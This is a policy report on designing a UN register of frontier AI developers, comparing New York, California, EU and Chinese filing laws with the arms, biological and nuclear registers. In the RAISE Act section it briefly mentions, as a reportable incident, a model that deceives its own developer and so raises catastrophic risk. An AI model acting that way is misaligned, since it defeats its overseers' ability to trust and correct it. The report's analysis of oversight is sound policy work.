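Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace the compute test with a spending test. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research towards AI with broad, human-like abilities in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models do, and that legislators can follow changes among companies more easily. Ball had already warned in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a fixed threshold for models would eventually cover smaller firms that might be unable to comply. The argument is plausible, but Ball and Ramakrishnan do not test it by counting the companies above $1 billion in successive years.

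Pellworm would fall well below the $1 billion spending threshold. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, its run costs about $50 million, and 300 staff at $500,000 each add $150 million, for a total of about $200 million. The spending test would therefore leave out a company whose model exceeded the EU's compute threshold. Spending is also hard to compare between countries because salaries differ, exchange rates move, and a state laboratory that gets its chips free can truthfully report a small budget.

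Revenue and staff numbers are worse criteria for listing companies. *The California Report* observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be small by measures such as headcount, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek built a very influential model as a small firm. The same criteria would include a large insurer or carmaker that was only trying out AI. A criterion based on AI spending would exclude such companies but could still miss another small developer like DeepSeek.

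Outsiders can check who meets a test based on computing clusters, because a very large data centre is hard to hide and draws as much electricity as a town. The owner is also known before any training starts. But owning chips is weak evidence of frontier work. Kumar and Manning assume that only 30 to 40 per cent of AI computing goes into training models for release, with the rest used for running models and for research experiments. A company that rents its chips would not appear unless the owner reported its customers. Belfield describes a roughly similar American requirement, under which companies notify the government of large data centres and of large cloud jobs for foreign customers.

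Of these criteria, measured capability is the closest to what governments care about and the hardest to use. McKernon and colleagues wanted to use it eventually, but judged the tests of 2024 inadequate and said that benchmarks for existing models were already obsolete. Results also arrive too late for a register meant to identify developers before they train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a dangerous result triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for one. This objection is weaker if a dangerous result only puts a company on a list, though the company may well expect regulators to use the list later.

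None of these tests seems good enough alone. A register could reasonably combine a compute threshold of about 10²⁵ FLOP, reports from cluster owners to find developers who haven't filed, and a procedure for adding organisations that both have missed. The EU has a precedent for such a procedure. Its regulator can consider a model's size, energy use, test results or number of business users as well as compute, and a scientific panel can alert it to models that the threshold leaves out.

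### Two attempts to list AGI projects from public sources

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research organisation, has twice tried to list everyone who was building AGI, though it had no power to make them answer. Seth Baum did the first survey alone. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017) identified 45 projects in 30 countries. Three years later, he and two colleagues found 72 projects in 37 countries.

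Both surveys drew on searches, mainly in English, of the web, scholarly databases and the field's journal and conference papers. The second also used Crunchbase, a database of companies; GitHub, where programmers share code; and suggestions from readers of the first. The surveys counted a project as active if it had published any evidence of activity in the previous three years, even if it had since closed.

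The second survey also showed that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017, and that Baum had found fewer than two-thirds of them in the first. Most of the omissions were small. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 survey, 37 were in the two smallest size bands, which go up to about 15 full-time staff, and the first survey appears to have included all the largest. Well-known organisations are therefore easy to find from public sources. If the pattern still holds, a compulsory register would add mainly small or secretive ones.

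Fitzgerald and colleagues found six projects that had been active in 2017 but were not publicly visible then, so they suggested that a similar number might be hidden in 2020. The estimate can't include projects that never went public.

The survey's inclusion rule shows the weakness of a test based on stated aims. Deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier systems, was already too common to include every group using it, so the survey left out groups that did only deep learning unless they said they were trying to build AGI. A company that did the same work but described it as better language software would not have qualified. Conversely, two of the four largest projects listed, alongside OpenAI and DeepMind, were Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, academic efforts based in Lausanne to simulate the brain. The survey listed many further projects in a separate appendix because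 they claimed to focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it.

Much of what a government might want to know was not public. Nine projects had identifiable military connections and two had none, but Fitzgerald and colleagues could not tell for the remaining 61. They could establish an attitude to safety for only 34 of the 72 projects, and could not identify a country for two. They used staff size as a rough substitute for measuring each project's capacity to build AGI, which depends on things like computing power and funding that often go unreported.

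The list also dated quickly, since 13 of the 70 projects active in 2017 had stopped by 2020.

More recent figures describe a much smaller group because they use a narrower definition. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten, about the number Belfield had suggested for the whole world a year earlier. Both estimates were made in passing, without a list of names, and neither seems a good basis for an international register. A fairly easy first step would be to repeat GCRI's exercise using a compute threshold instead of a stated aim.

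### Hard cases

**Subsidiaries and joint ventures.** Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the GCRI survey lists DeepMind under its own name. A register would need to name both companies, since a government with an urgent question would want to reach the laboratory, and a regulator may want the parent company. A developer could also avoid being listed by splitting its work among subsidiaries. It could divide $1.2 billion of research spending among four subsidiaries at $300 million each. It could also have one subsidiary pre-train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another add 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, so that neither reached 10²⁵. American banking and labour law address similar evasion by treating companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious in an industry with so few large developers. An international register would need its own definition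 of control. If two parents own a venture equally, the simplest course is to list the venture and name both parents.

**University groups.** Universities can't pay for the very largest runs. Belfield argued that no academic group, open-source group or start-up could pay for the frontier runs he expected by 2030, which might need data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars. But a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is far lower, and a national research programme or a consortium of rich universities could pay a computing bill like Pellworm's, which was about $50 million. It would then make sense to list the university, because a research group usually can't sign a legal declaration. The GCRI survey found 15 projects based at least partly in academic institutions, and a compute test would probably exclude nearly all of them.

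**Government and military programmes.** The register would depend most on goodwill for these programmes, because the government collecting the declarations would be declaring its own work. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues found only two projects wholly within a government, both in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and no sign that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. They noted that such a programme might well be secret. States would almost certainly insist on an exemption for classified work. If they get one, the register should list the exemption so that nobody takes a missing entry as proof that no programme exists. The register could still name a private company above the threshold, even if it omitted the company's military contracts.

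**Open-source collectives.** Seven of the 72 projects had no formal institution behind them. A loose group of volunteers has no address to register, but whoever owns or rents the machines could make the declaration. This would fail if volunteers learned to train a frontier model across thousands of home computers, one of the developments that Belfield says would undermine compute-based governance generally.

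Models with published parameters raise a different problem, because anyone can modify them. Kumar and Manning note that EU duties may extend to some companies that do. A register that listed everyone who modified a model would soon be unusable. If it counted only the compute that each modifier added, it would leave out nearly all of them, though some of their models could still be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if hazardous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, rules for the largest developers may no longer be adequate.

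**Contractors and cloud providers.** A frontier developer may buy data, chips and computing time from other companies. Listing all of these suppliers would make the register a directory of the whole industry. The developer is better defined as whoever decides to start the training and controls the finished model. A contractor that trains a model for a client would then appear only in the client's entry. Cloud providers belong in a separate category for owners of large clusters, with a note that they do not necessarily train frontier models themselves.

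### Should the register name individual researchers?

The best argument for naming researchers is that expertise moves with people. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection, including two of its founders. Inflection had trained its own large models, and a register of companies would have listed it as before, although most of the people who could build a frontier model had left. The same problem appears on a smaller scale in GCRI's surveys, where the number of active academic projects fell from 21 to 15 between 2017 and 2020, mainly because their leaders left, often for other AI work. GCRI identifies most of the projects by the name of the person in charge, since a small group may have little else to identify it by.

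Listing researchers by name could also alert governments earlier than company filings would. If 20 senior engineers left a leading laboratory for an unknown company in another country, that company might be worth watching long before it trained a model. But using the register this way would be intelligence work, and governments would be tracking people who had done nothing except change jobs.

Other high-risk fields do record individuals. McKernon and colleagues describe the US register of organisations that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins, which records who has access to them and requires background checks on key people. That register is meant to keep physical substances from people who might misuse them. No register can keep a frontier researcher's knowledge from spreading, and a list of names without background checks would offer none of the protection that the pathogen register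 is designed to provide.

Data-protection law would make a general list hard to compile. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation covers any information about an identifiable person, including a name and a job title. An organisation needs a legal ground to handle this information and may collect only what its purpose requires. A company in Paris could not rely on a UN resolution alone, because a legal obligation counts as a ground only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state. The regulation also restricts transfers of personal data to international organisations, and China's Personal Information Protection Law sets its own conditions for sending personal data abroad.

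Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice suggest that a register could more easily justify publishing the names of people who formally represent a company than those of thousands of employees who don't, though neither case concerned researchers. In 2017 the court held that an Italian businessman, Salvatore Manni, had no general right to have his name removed from a public companies register that showed he had run a firm that went bankrupt. In 2022 it struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of the people who ultimately own or control companies.

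Security is at least as strong an objection. Foreign intelligence services could use a list of researchers, with their employers and specialities, to find people to recruit, and criminals could use it to find people to threaten or deceive. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level could probably stop a criminal gang or a disloyal employee. Many researchers already publish under their own names, and Fitzgerald and colleagues could estimate the size of some projects from LinkedIn, but an official list would confirm which of those profiles were genuine and current, and would add the people who had chosen to stay off the internet.

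Staff turnover would make a list of individual researchers unreliable. If 20 developers each had 300 researchers, the list would contain 6,000 names. If 15 per cent of them changed jobs every year, the register's keeper would have to record 900 moves a year, and would depend on former employers to report them promptly.

The register would still need a named contact for each developer. Company law already has a similar requirement. McKernon and colleagues explain that a company that registers must name an agent, either a person or another organisation, who can accept legal papers on its behalf. A frontier developer could similarly appoint a responsible officer, with a deputy and a phone line that somebody always answers. The public entry could list only the office, while governments received the names in confidence. The officer would know this before taking the post, which removes much of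 the privacy objection.

Staff numbers by role would give governments some of what they might want from a list of researchers. A filing could include the number of people working on training, safety and security, and a sudden fall in training staff would have shown what happened at Inflection. The numbers should be given in bands, because exact figures would identify a company's only specialist in biological risks. GCRI's bands would need extending, because the top one began at about 50 full-time staff and would put Pellworm in the same class as Google.

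## What would an entry contain, and how much do national laws already collect?

An entry that only identifies a developer would fit on one page. Two designs for national registers of AI models are detailed enough to borrow from. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) argued for a register in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a short article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute. A year later, McKernon and colleagues turned the idea into a field-by-field form. The two designs' agreement is weak evidence because Hadfield was an author of both, and Cuéllar and O’Reilly collaborated on the second. Hadfield had also advised OpenAI on policy since 2018.

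Both designs would require fairly little of developers. Hadfield and colleagues wanted developers to describe a model's size, training methods, data and known capabilities to the government in confidence, with no other substantive duties at first. McKernon and colleagues would collect only the information necessary for the register's purpose. They advise against including licences or compulsory safety standards because the tests these rules would rely on are still immature. They also expect licensing to slow releases and provoke opposition from the laboratories.

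Existing registers vary widely in how much information they require. The American register of food facilities, on which Wilson based his proposal, requires a name, an address, contact details and the kinds of food handled. In the European Union, a company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical a year must also file safety and toxicology data. A register that collected only identifying information would be closer to the American one.

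If a register of institutions followed the advice to collect only what it needs, it would drop most of McKernon and colleagues' own form, which mainly covers the model. It would keep what they call basic information: legal and trading names, company number, legal structure, addresses, and contact details that include an emergency number. They put ownership, parent companies and staff numbers in a second list of facts that may be less vital or practical to share. Ownership matters more in a register of institutions, because a government needs to know who controls a laboratory to know who is responsible for it.

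### A model entry

The entry below is for Pellworm Labs, the invented company with 300 staff and 10,000 rented chips. It combines fields from the two designs with some from New York's law. The decisions about who can see each field are suggestions.

| Field | Pellworm's entry | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Pellworm Labs Ltd, company number, registered address, no other trading names | Everyone |
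| Ownership | Two investment funds with 20 per cent each; two founders with 27 per cent each | Companies and funds: everyone. Individuals: governments |
| Sites | Head office; one research office; chips in a rented data centre abroad | Towns: everyone. Address of the data centre: governments |
| Contact officer | Head of security, with a deputy and a 24-hour telephone line | The office held: everyone. Names and numbers: governments |
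| Kind of work | Trains general-purpose language models; none released | Everyone |
| Staff | 250–499 in all; 100–249 in training, 10–24 in safety, 10–24 in security | Total: everyone. Roles: governments |
| Computing capacity | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations a year | Governments |
| Safety policy | None published | Everyone |
| Last update | Date, and the source of each fact | Everyone |
| Model parameters, training data, detailed design, client list, names of employees | Left out | Nobody, because the register would not collect them |

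Computing capacity needs the most careful definition. Pellworm's planned model takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, but the company's chips could do far more in a year:

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 31,500,000 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations.

The first figure describes one model, while the second indicates what the company could train next, which is more useful to a government and to a rival. A band whose upper limit is ten times its lower limit hides most of the detail from both. Such a band also makes checking easier, since an outside estimate that is wrong by a factor of two will often still fall within it. McKernon and colleagues ask for more precision, with training compute accurate to within 10 per cent and the number of training tokens to within 5 per cent. Few outsiders could check figures that exact without the company's records.

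The register's keeper might want to publish national totals for computing capacity to show how concentrated the field is. If a country had only one developer, the national total would reveal that company's capacity. Totals for groups of countries would avoid this.

The safety-policy field should hold a link and a date, or the words "none published". If the keeper graded the policies, the register would become a safety regulator and would need staff qualified to judge their substance.

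The last row of the table lists material to leave out of the register because a leak would do more harm than registering it would do good. Hadfield and colleagues said that developers should keep the models and the files used to train them. McKernon and colleagues wanted the register to include a high-level description of each model's design, but warned that its staff should be extremely cautious about storing anything that could help someone build a more advanced model. They also left out the sources of training data at first, because they expected developers to resist so strongly that the whole register might be delayed. A register that only lists institutions would not need any of this material.

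McKernon and colleagues recommend that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. They think quarterly reports, which the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, would put constant pressure on laboratories and reveal little more, and that year-old entries would be out of date. Twice a year seems about right for staff and capacity, but it is too slow for the emergency telephone number, which the company should correct within days.

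### Why a list of models is a different thing

Under McKernon and colleagues' design, a developer registers a model before giving the public access to it. They accepted that a model can do harm before then, during testing or if someone steals it, but decided against earlier registration because early figures are unreliable, many models never reach the public, and governments would need far more staff to follow them all.

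Most of these difficulties disappear when the entry describes an institution. Pellworm can file its name, owners and telephone number on the first day, because they do not depend on how its training run turns out. The entry would also cover experimental models like the one behind the Medicare intrusion, but only in the sense that a government would know whose they were.

A register of models also needs a rule for what counts as a new model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a family of eight models, and at least fifty could now go under that name. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer register a family as a whole. A new version would need a full filing only if its size, training compute or data exceeded the family's previous maximum by a set margin, such as 20 per cent, or if it showed a similar jump in certain dangerous abilities. If Pellworm's first model had 400 billion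 parameters, one with 470 billion would need only a new name on the list, while one with 490 billion would need a full filing. Companies also merge and split, but much less often than they release new versions.

The penalties in both designs suit a UN register less well than the fields do. Hadfield and colleagues would make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, and would remove a model from the register for inadequate or deceptive disclosure, so the register's keeper could take a model off the market. McKernon and colleagues would require business users to check that a model is registered, and would fine non-compliant developers a percentage of their turnover. Of these penalties, only the fine would suit an identification-only register.

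### What developers must file now

New York comes closest to having a register of frontier institutions. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened an online registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large developers must register by the day the law takes effect. DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the scheme.

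The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large", and must register, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Pellworm meets neither the computing condition nor the revenue condition.

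Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires large developers to file a short registration statement. Each must give all the names it does business under, the address of its head office and any offices in New York, and three contacts in order of priority. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, and everyone who did in the past five years. If the parent company trades on a stock exchange, only owners of 50 per cent or more count. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or any important fact changes. Developers also share the cost of running the scheme.

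DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The law does not settle whether the list will include the owners' names.

The same section forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the section gives DIGIT no express power to reject a complete statement. DIGIT can decide what further information the statement must contain, so the requirement's effect depends largely on how far the office uses that power. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, less than 0.1% of the roughly $1.4 million a day that the smallest company covered takes in. The state can also take action against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

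Registered developers must do much more than identify themselves. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and every three months they must send DIGIT a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* puts the deadline for these summaries at 30 days after the end of each quarter. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. It covers death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm on a catastrophic scale, and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Medicare intrusion would probably not have qualified, based on the published facts.

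California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish much of the same information but has no comparable requirement to file names, owners and contacts. The required frameworks and model reports are identical to New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law firm Jones Walker contrasts this with New York's choice of a financial regulator known for aggressive enforcement on cybersecurity. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, with independent safety audits added.

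The EU has a notification duty and a public list, but both concern models. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as having "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The Commission must publish and update a list of these models while protecting trade secrets. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it whom the authorities can contact. Pellworm would have to notify the Commission if it planned to offer its model in Europe.

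China's filing rules cover far more companies because they apply to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, a test that has little to do with the frontier. McKernon and colleagues describe a filing that is due within ten days of launch and includes the provider's name, the field of use and a self-assessment. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, publishes lists of the filed algorithms and generative AI services. Generative services also undergo a security assessment, so in practice their filing works more like an approval. A laboratory that trained models only for its own use would not need to file.

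The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement under President Biden's 2023 executive order. Companies had to report current and planned training of models using more than 10²⁶ operations, who owned the finished parameters, how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. The order also covered the location and computing power of very large computing clusters. No model had reached the threshold when McKernon and colleagues wrote in September 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

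| Law and status, December 2026 | Who files | What | To whom | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act: portal open, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Names, addresses, owners, three contacts; risk summaries and incidents | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | List of developers and safety frameworks: yes. Contacts, risk summaries and incident reports: no |
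| California, SB 53: in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Safety frameworks, model reports, incidents | Office of Emergency Services, for incidents | Frameworks and model reports: yes |
| Illinois, SB 315: in effect from the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California, plus independent audits | State authorities | Frameworks: yes |
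| EU, AI Act: in force | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or that the Commission designates | Notice that a model meets the threshold, with evidence | European Commission | List of models: yes. Evidence: no |
| China, rules of 2021 to 2023: in force | Providers of services that could influence public opinion | Name, field of use, self-assessment | Cyberspace Administration of China | Lists of filed services: yes. Full assessments: no |
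| United States, order of 2023: revoked January 2025 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP; owners of very large clusters | Training plans, security, test results; cluster locations | Commerce Department | No |

### Compiling a UN register from these filings

McKernon and colleagues hoped that countries would recognise one another's registrations and might eventually share a single international register. A UN office could start without waiting for either, because it can copy whatever New York, the EU and China publish.

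Suppose Brackwater Systems, another invented company, has its head office in New York, earns $2 billion a year and sells a model in America and Europe that was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The UN office would find the company on New York's list and its model on the EU's. It would first have to confirm that both entries refer to the same business, which may use different subsidiaries in each place. Matching names is unreliable, especially across alphabets. Many companies already have a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that banks use to identify the parties to financial trades, and the office could ask each developer for one.

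The office would then group models under their developers, add a link to the safety framework on Brackwater's website, and note the law under which each fact was disclosed. It would send Brackwater the draft to correct before publication. The entry would now have a legal name, a rough description of the work, a safety policy and a date.

The entry would still lack a contact officer. DIGIT has three names for Brackwater, but the law forbids it to publish them. New York is not a member of the UN, and the federal government, which would provide the national contact point, no longer collects this information. The RAISE Act allows DIGIT to send incident reports and risk summaries to other governmental bodies, but that provision does not mention the contacts. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that American states could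 exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. A UN office would need its own arrangement. The simplest solution is to ask Brackwater directly, since it has already given the three names to New York and could easily send them to the UN as well.

Staff numbers and computing capacity would stay blank for almost every developer. New York's form covers neither, and a notice to the European Commission covers the computing used for one model, not the developer's capacity. The 2023 American order would have supplied some of the missing data on computing capacity. The list of sites would be incomplete, because New York asks only for the head office and offices within the state. Ownership details would depend on what DIGIT chooses to publish.

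Pellworm's entry would contain even less. If the company offered its model in Europe, the office could take the model's name from the EU list and work out who made it. If Pellworm sold only at home, in a country without a filing law, the office would have nothing to copy.

China's published lists, by contrast, are too broad. They contain hundreds of services, many of which run on another developer's model. Only the Chinese authorities could easily mark the few companies that train frontier systems themselves.

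Universities and governments would be largely missing. The RAISE Act exempts academic research at accredited colleges in New York, along with Empire AI, a computing consortium that serves the state's universities. It also limits developers to individuals, businesses and other non-governmental organisations, so a federal laboratory would not have to file. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

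Most UN member states would have no entries, in many cases because nobody there trains frontier models. But a reader could not tell such a country from one that had a developer and no law for identifying it. Each government with no entries could send an annual statement that it had looked and knew of no qualifying developer. Within an entry, the office should also distinguish between information that nobody collects, information that a government is withholding, and a true zero.

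### How to check an entry, and find a missing one

Hadfield and colleagues expected registration to separate scrupulous developers from the rest, because those who avoided it would stand out and attract attention from law enforcement. But a company that does not file stands out only if some other record shows that it exists and is doing frontier work. If Pellworm never filed, several kinds of record might reveal it, some more reliably than others.

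**Company records** would confirm Pellworm's legal name, directors and address, and in some countries its owners. They are the best way to check the first two rows of the entry and to find subsidiaries. They would give little evidence that Pellworm was a frontier developer, since its stated business might be "software". Annual accounts could reveal the $200 million it spends, but British private companies have nine months after their financial year ends to file them, and most private American companies never publish any.

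Publications and hiring are more informative. A company that advertises for engineers who have run 10,000 chips at once is probably training large AI models. Staff profiles on LinkedIn would also give a rough check on the declared number of employees. These methods work well for ordinary companies but badly for secret programmes, although a sudden lack of publications can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. An analyst today could look for groups of researchers who stop publishing at about the same time, but this would produce a lot of false alarms because many of them would simply have joined a company that discourages publication.

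**Electricity use and satellite images** can reveal very large data centres, but Pellworm's cluster is much smaller than those. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the total is

10,000 × 1.4 kW = 14 megawatts,

or about as much as 12,000 American homes. Plenty of data centres that have nothing to do with AI use that much. A site that drew a gigawatt could hold about 700,000 such chips, and an analyst could hardly miss it. Even then, the images would show a building and perhaps its owner's name, but not who rents the machines inside or whether they are training a model. Satellites are therefore better at testing whether a big developer has understated its capacity than at finding a company like Pellworm.

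**Cloud providers' records** would reveal Pellworm's run much more easily. The provider bills Pellworm for about 25 million chip-hours and knows that the chips ran together almost without a break, which is typical of training. Suppose a law made providers report every customer that used more than 10 million chip-hours a year. Pellworm could avoid a report by renting about 8 million from each of three providers, although splitting one run between distant sites would slow it down. It could also rent through a shell company. To detect either method, the authorities would have to combine reports from different providers and trace the customers to their real owners. Providers would not give a UN office these records just because it asked, so national governments would have to collect them.

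Belfield wanted **a register of AI chips** for controlling exports, but it could also serve as a check on a register of developers. The manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number when the chip left the factory. Buyer and seller would both confirm each sale, so that a seller could not invent a buyer to hide chips it had kept. Cloud providers would report long rentals, and owners would report lost or scrapped chips. An official could then search for anyone who held or rented 10,000 advanced chips but was missing from the register of developers.

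Such a search could find Pellworm before it trained anything. It could also find a government programme if the state had bought its chips on the open market and agreed to report them, which is a large assumption. The search could miss smuggled chips, chips sold before the register began, and chips with false serial numbers. Manufacturers could make forgery harder by building a secret key into each chip to prove its identity. The rules would probably exempt small buyers, to spare people who want a fast machine for video editing. But a company could then collect 10,000 chips through a hundred shell companies that each bought a hundred.

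A chip register would also need millions of entries, with a new one for every sale and long rental, while the register of developers it was used to check might have a few dozen. It would reveal the commercial dealings of companies that do no frontier work. A UN office that only wanted working telephone numbers for developers could not justify building one. If governments built a chip register for export control, the office could ask them to search it for developers missing from the UN register and report only those names.

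A match in any of these records is only a reason to inquire, since a company might be using 10,000 chips to forecast the weather. The office could write to the company through its national contact point and record the answer. Each fact in the public register should be labelled as declared by the company, supplied by a government or estimated by outside researchers, so that nobody mistakes an estimate for a declaration.

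## What have existing international registers achieved?

The UN and its related bodies keep registers of arms deliveries, biological laboratories, nuclear research and satellites, the oldest since 1962. Governments submit the entries for all four, even when the work belongs to a private company. The registers have mostly recorded what governments were willing to disclose. This has helped trace who owns a satellite, but has been of little use against a state that wanted to hide a weapons programme.

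### Arms deliveries

The General Assembly created the UN Register of Conventional Arms in 1991, after Iraq built up a large arsenal of imported weapons and invaded Kuwait. The Assembly asks every member state to report its imports and exports for the previous year in seven classes of heavy weapon, from battle tanks to missiles. States also report small arms, and may add the weapons they hold or buy from their own factories. Reporting is voluntary, and states that don't report face no penalty.

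According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 175 of the UN's 193 members have reported to the Register at least once. That total overstates participation, since a state that filed once in the 1990s and never again still counts. Annual participation peaked at about 120 states in the early 2000s and has since fallen by roughly half. UNODA still estimates that the Register covers around 90 per cent of the world's arms trade by volume, because the biggest exporters report fairly consistently.

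The UN Register of Conventional Arms could lose half its participants and still be useful, because either of the two governments involved in a delivery can report it. If the seller reports 40 tanks, the deal is on record even if the buyer files nothing. When both report, anyone can compare the entries, which often differ in numbers or dates, but the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs has no power to investigate the differences. A deal that both governments want to keep secret will not appear.

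A register of AI developers would also depend on a few large countries. American and Chinese institutions produced 88 per cent of the notable models in the UN Scientific Panel's count for 2025. The register could therefore be fairly complete if those two governments took part, and the absence of either would weaken it more than the absence of a hundred other countries.

China stopped reporting to the arms register in 1998 because the United States had included its arms sales to Taiwan, and resumed in 2007. An AI register would face the same dispute as soon as a company in Taipei met the threshold for registration. The IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, handles the issue by adding a footnote, "And Taiwan, China", to its count of 191 states with safeguards agreements, which allow it to inspect nuclear material.

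States with no imports or exports to declare can file a nil report. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) also offers a "rolling" version, which stays valid for three years if the state expects no trade in major weapons during that time. Most countries have no frontier AI developer and could file a nil AI declaration in the same way, although a country could gain its first developer well within three years.

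### Biological laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about one another's work, and the first exchange took place in 1987. These declarations, known as confidence-building measures, are the closest existing match to a list of research institutions. Members have made a political commitment to submit them, but the treaty does not require it.

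The declarations cover six subjects, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025): research centres and biodefence programmes, outbreaks of disease, publication of research, legislation, past weapons programmes, and vaccine factories. The first part of the unit's *How to submit* form covers research centres and laboratories. A state lists its maximum-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous organisms, rather than every biology department in the country. It gives each laboratory's name, address, responsible organisation, funding sources and general line of work.

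For biodefence sites, the form also covers the number of scientists, engineers and technicians, and how many of the staff are military, but not their names. An entry for Pellworm Labs that gave staff numbers by role but no names would follow a practice that governments have accepted for decades in a more sensitive field.

Participation was poor for most of that time, with fewer than half the parties reporting in any year until about 2021. The Implementation Support Unit has since put the record at 113 states, about 60 per cent of the Convention's 189 parties. By 12 September 2025, 108 states had already filed in a round that the Unit expected to beat that record. CBW Events (2025), which reports on meetings about chemical and biological weapons, notes in its account of the August 2025 talks that the growth was especially marked among states filing for the first time.

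The quality of the filings is harder to judge. In *BWC confidence building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list the system's weaknesses as including doubts about completeness and accuracy, too little analysis, and restricted access. The support unit, which has only four posts, collects and circulates the declarations but does not assess them. According to its *CBM statistics*, the unit publishes a state's report only if that state agrees. Readers outside government therefore cannot always see what a state declared, even when the unit's list shows that it submitted a report.

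Figures from the Middle East suggest that contact details are easier to collect than annual reports. Of the Convention's 19 parties in the region, 18 have given the support unit a national contact point. Seventeen have filed at least one declaration since 1987, and 12 had filed in the 2025 round by that September. A state can name an office in one letter, but to complete the forms it must gather facts from several ministries every spring. The contact list may be less useful than it looks, because the support unit does not report how many of the 18 offices answer.

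That is mildly encouraging for the most modest use of an AI register, knowing whom to contact. For more ambitious uses, the biological declarations mainly show that governments can list laboratories publicly without much harm. The declarations have also given officials a standard set of facts to ask about, and a few states have used them to admit to old weapons programmes, usually long after the programmes ended.

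### Nuclear research that inspectors can follow up

The IAEA's older agreements let its inspectors visit only the nuclear sites that a state had declared, and only certain areas of those. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, Iraq and North Korea both got round these inspections fairly easily. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement between a state and the agency that requires the state to declare more and lets inspectors visit more places.

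The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) requires a government to describe and locate any research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it pays for, authorises or controls, anywhere in the world, even if the research involves no nuclear material. The fuel cycle runs from uranium processing through enrichment and reactors to the treatment of waste. Basic and theoretical science is exempt, as is research on medical uses. The government must also submit its general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

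The rule for private research is weaker than the rule for government research. If a company works on enrichment, reprocessing or certain dangerous wastes without government money or control, the state must only make "every reasonable effort" to report it. The clause does not cover private research on other parts of the fuel cycle. The negotiators evidently thought that a government could report more fully on its own institutes than on private ones. If the same distinction were applied to frontier AI, nearly all the important laboratories would come under the weaker rule.

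A state files its first declaration within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force and updates it by 15 May each year. If nothing has changed, the state must confirm this so that the agency doesn't mistake a missed update for an unchanged programme.

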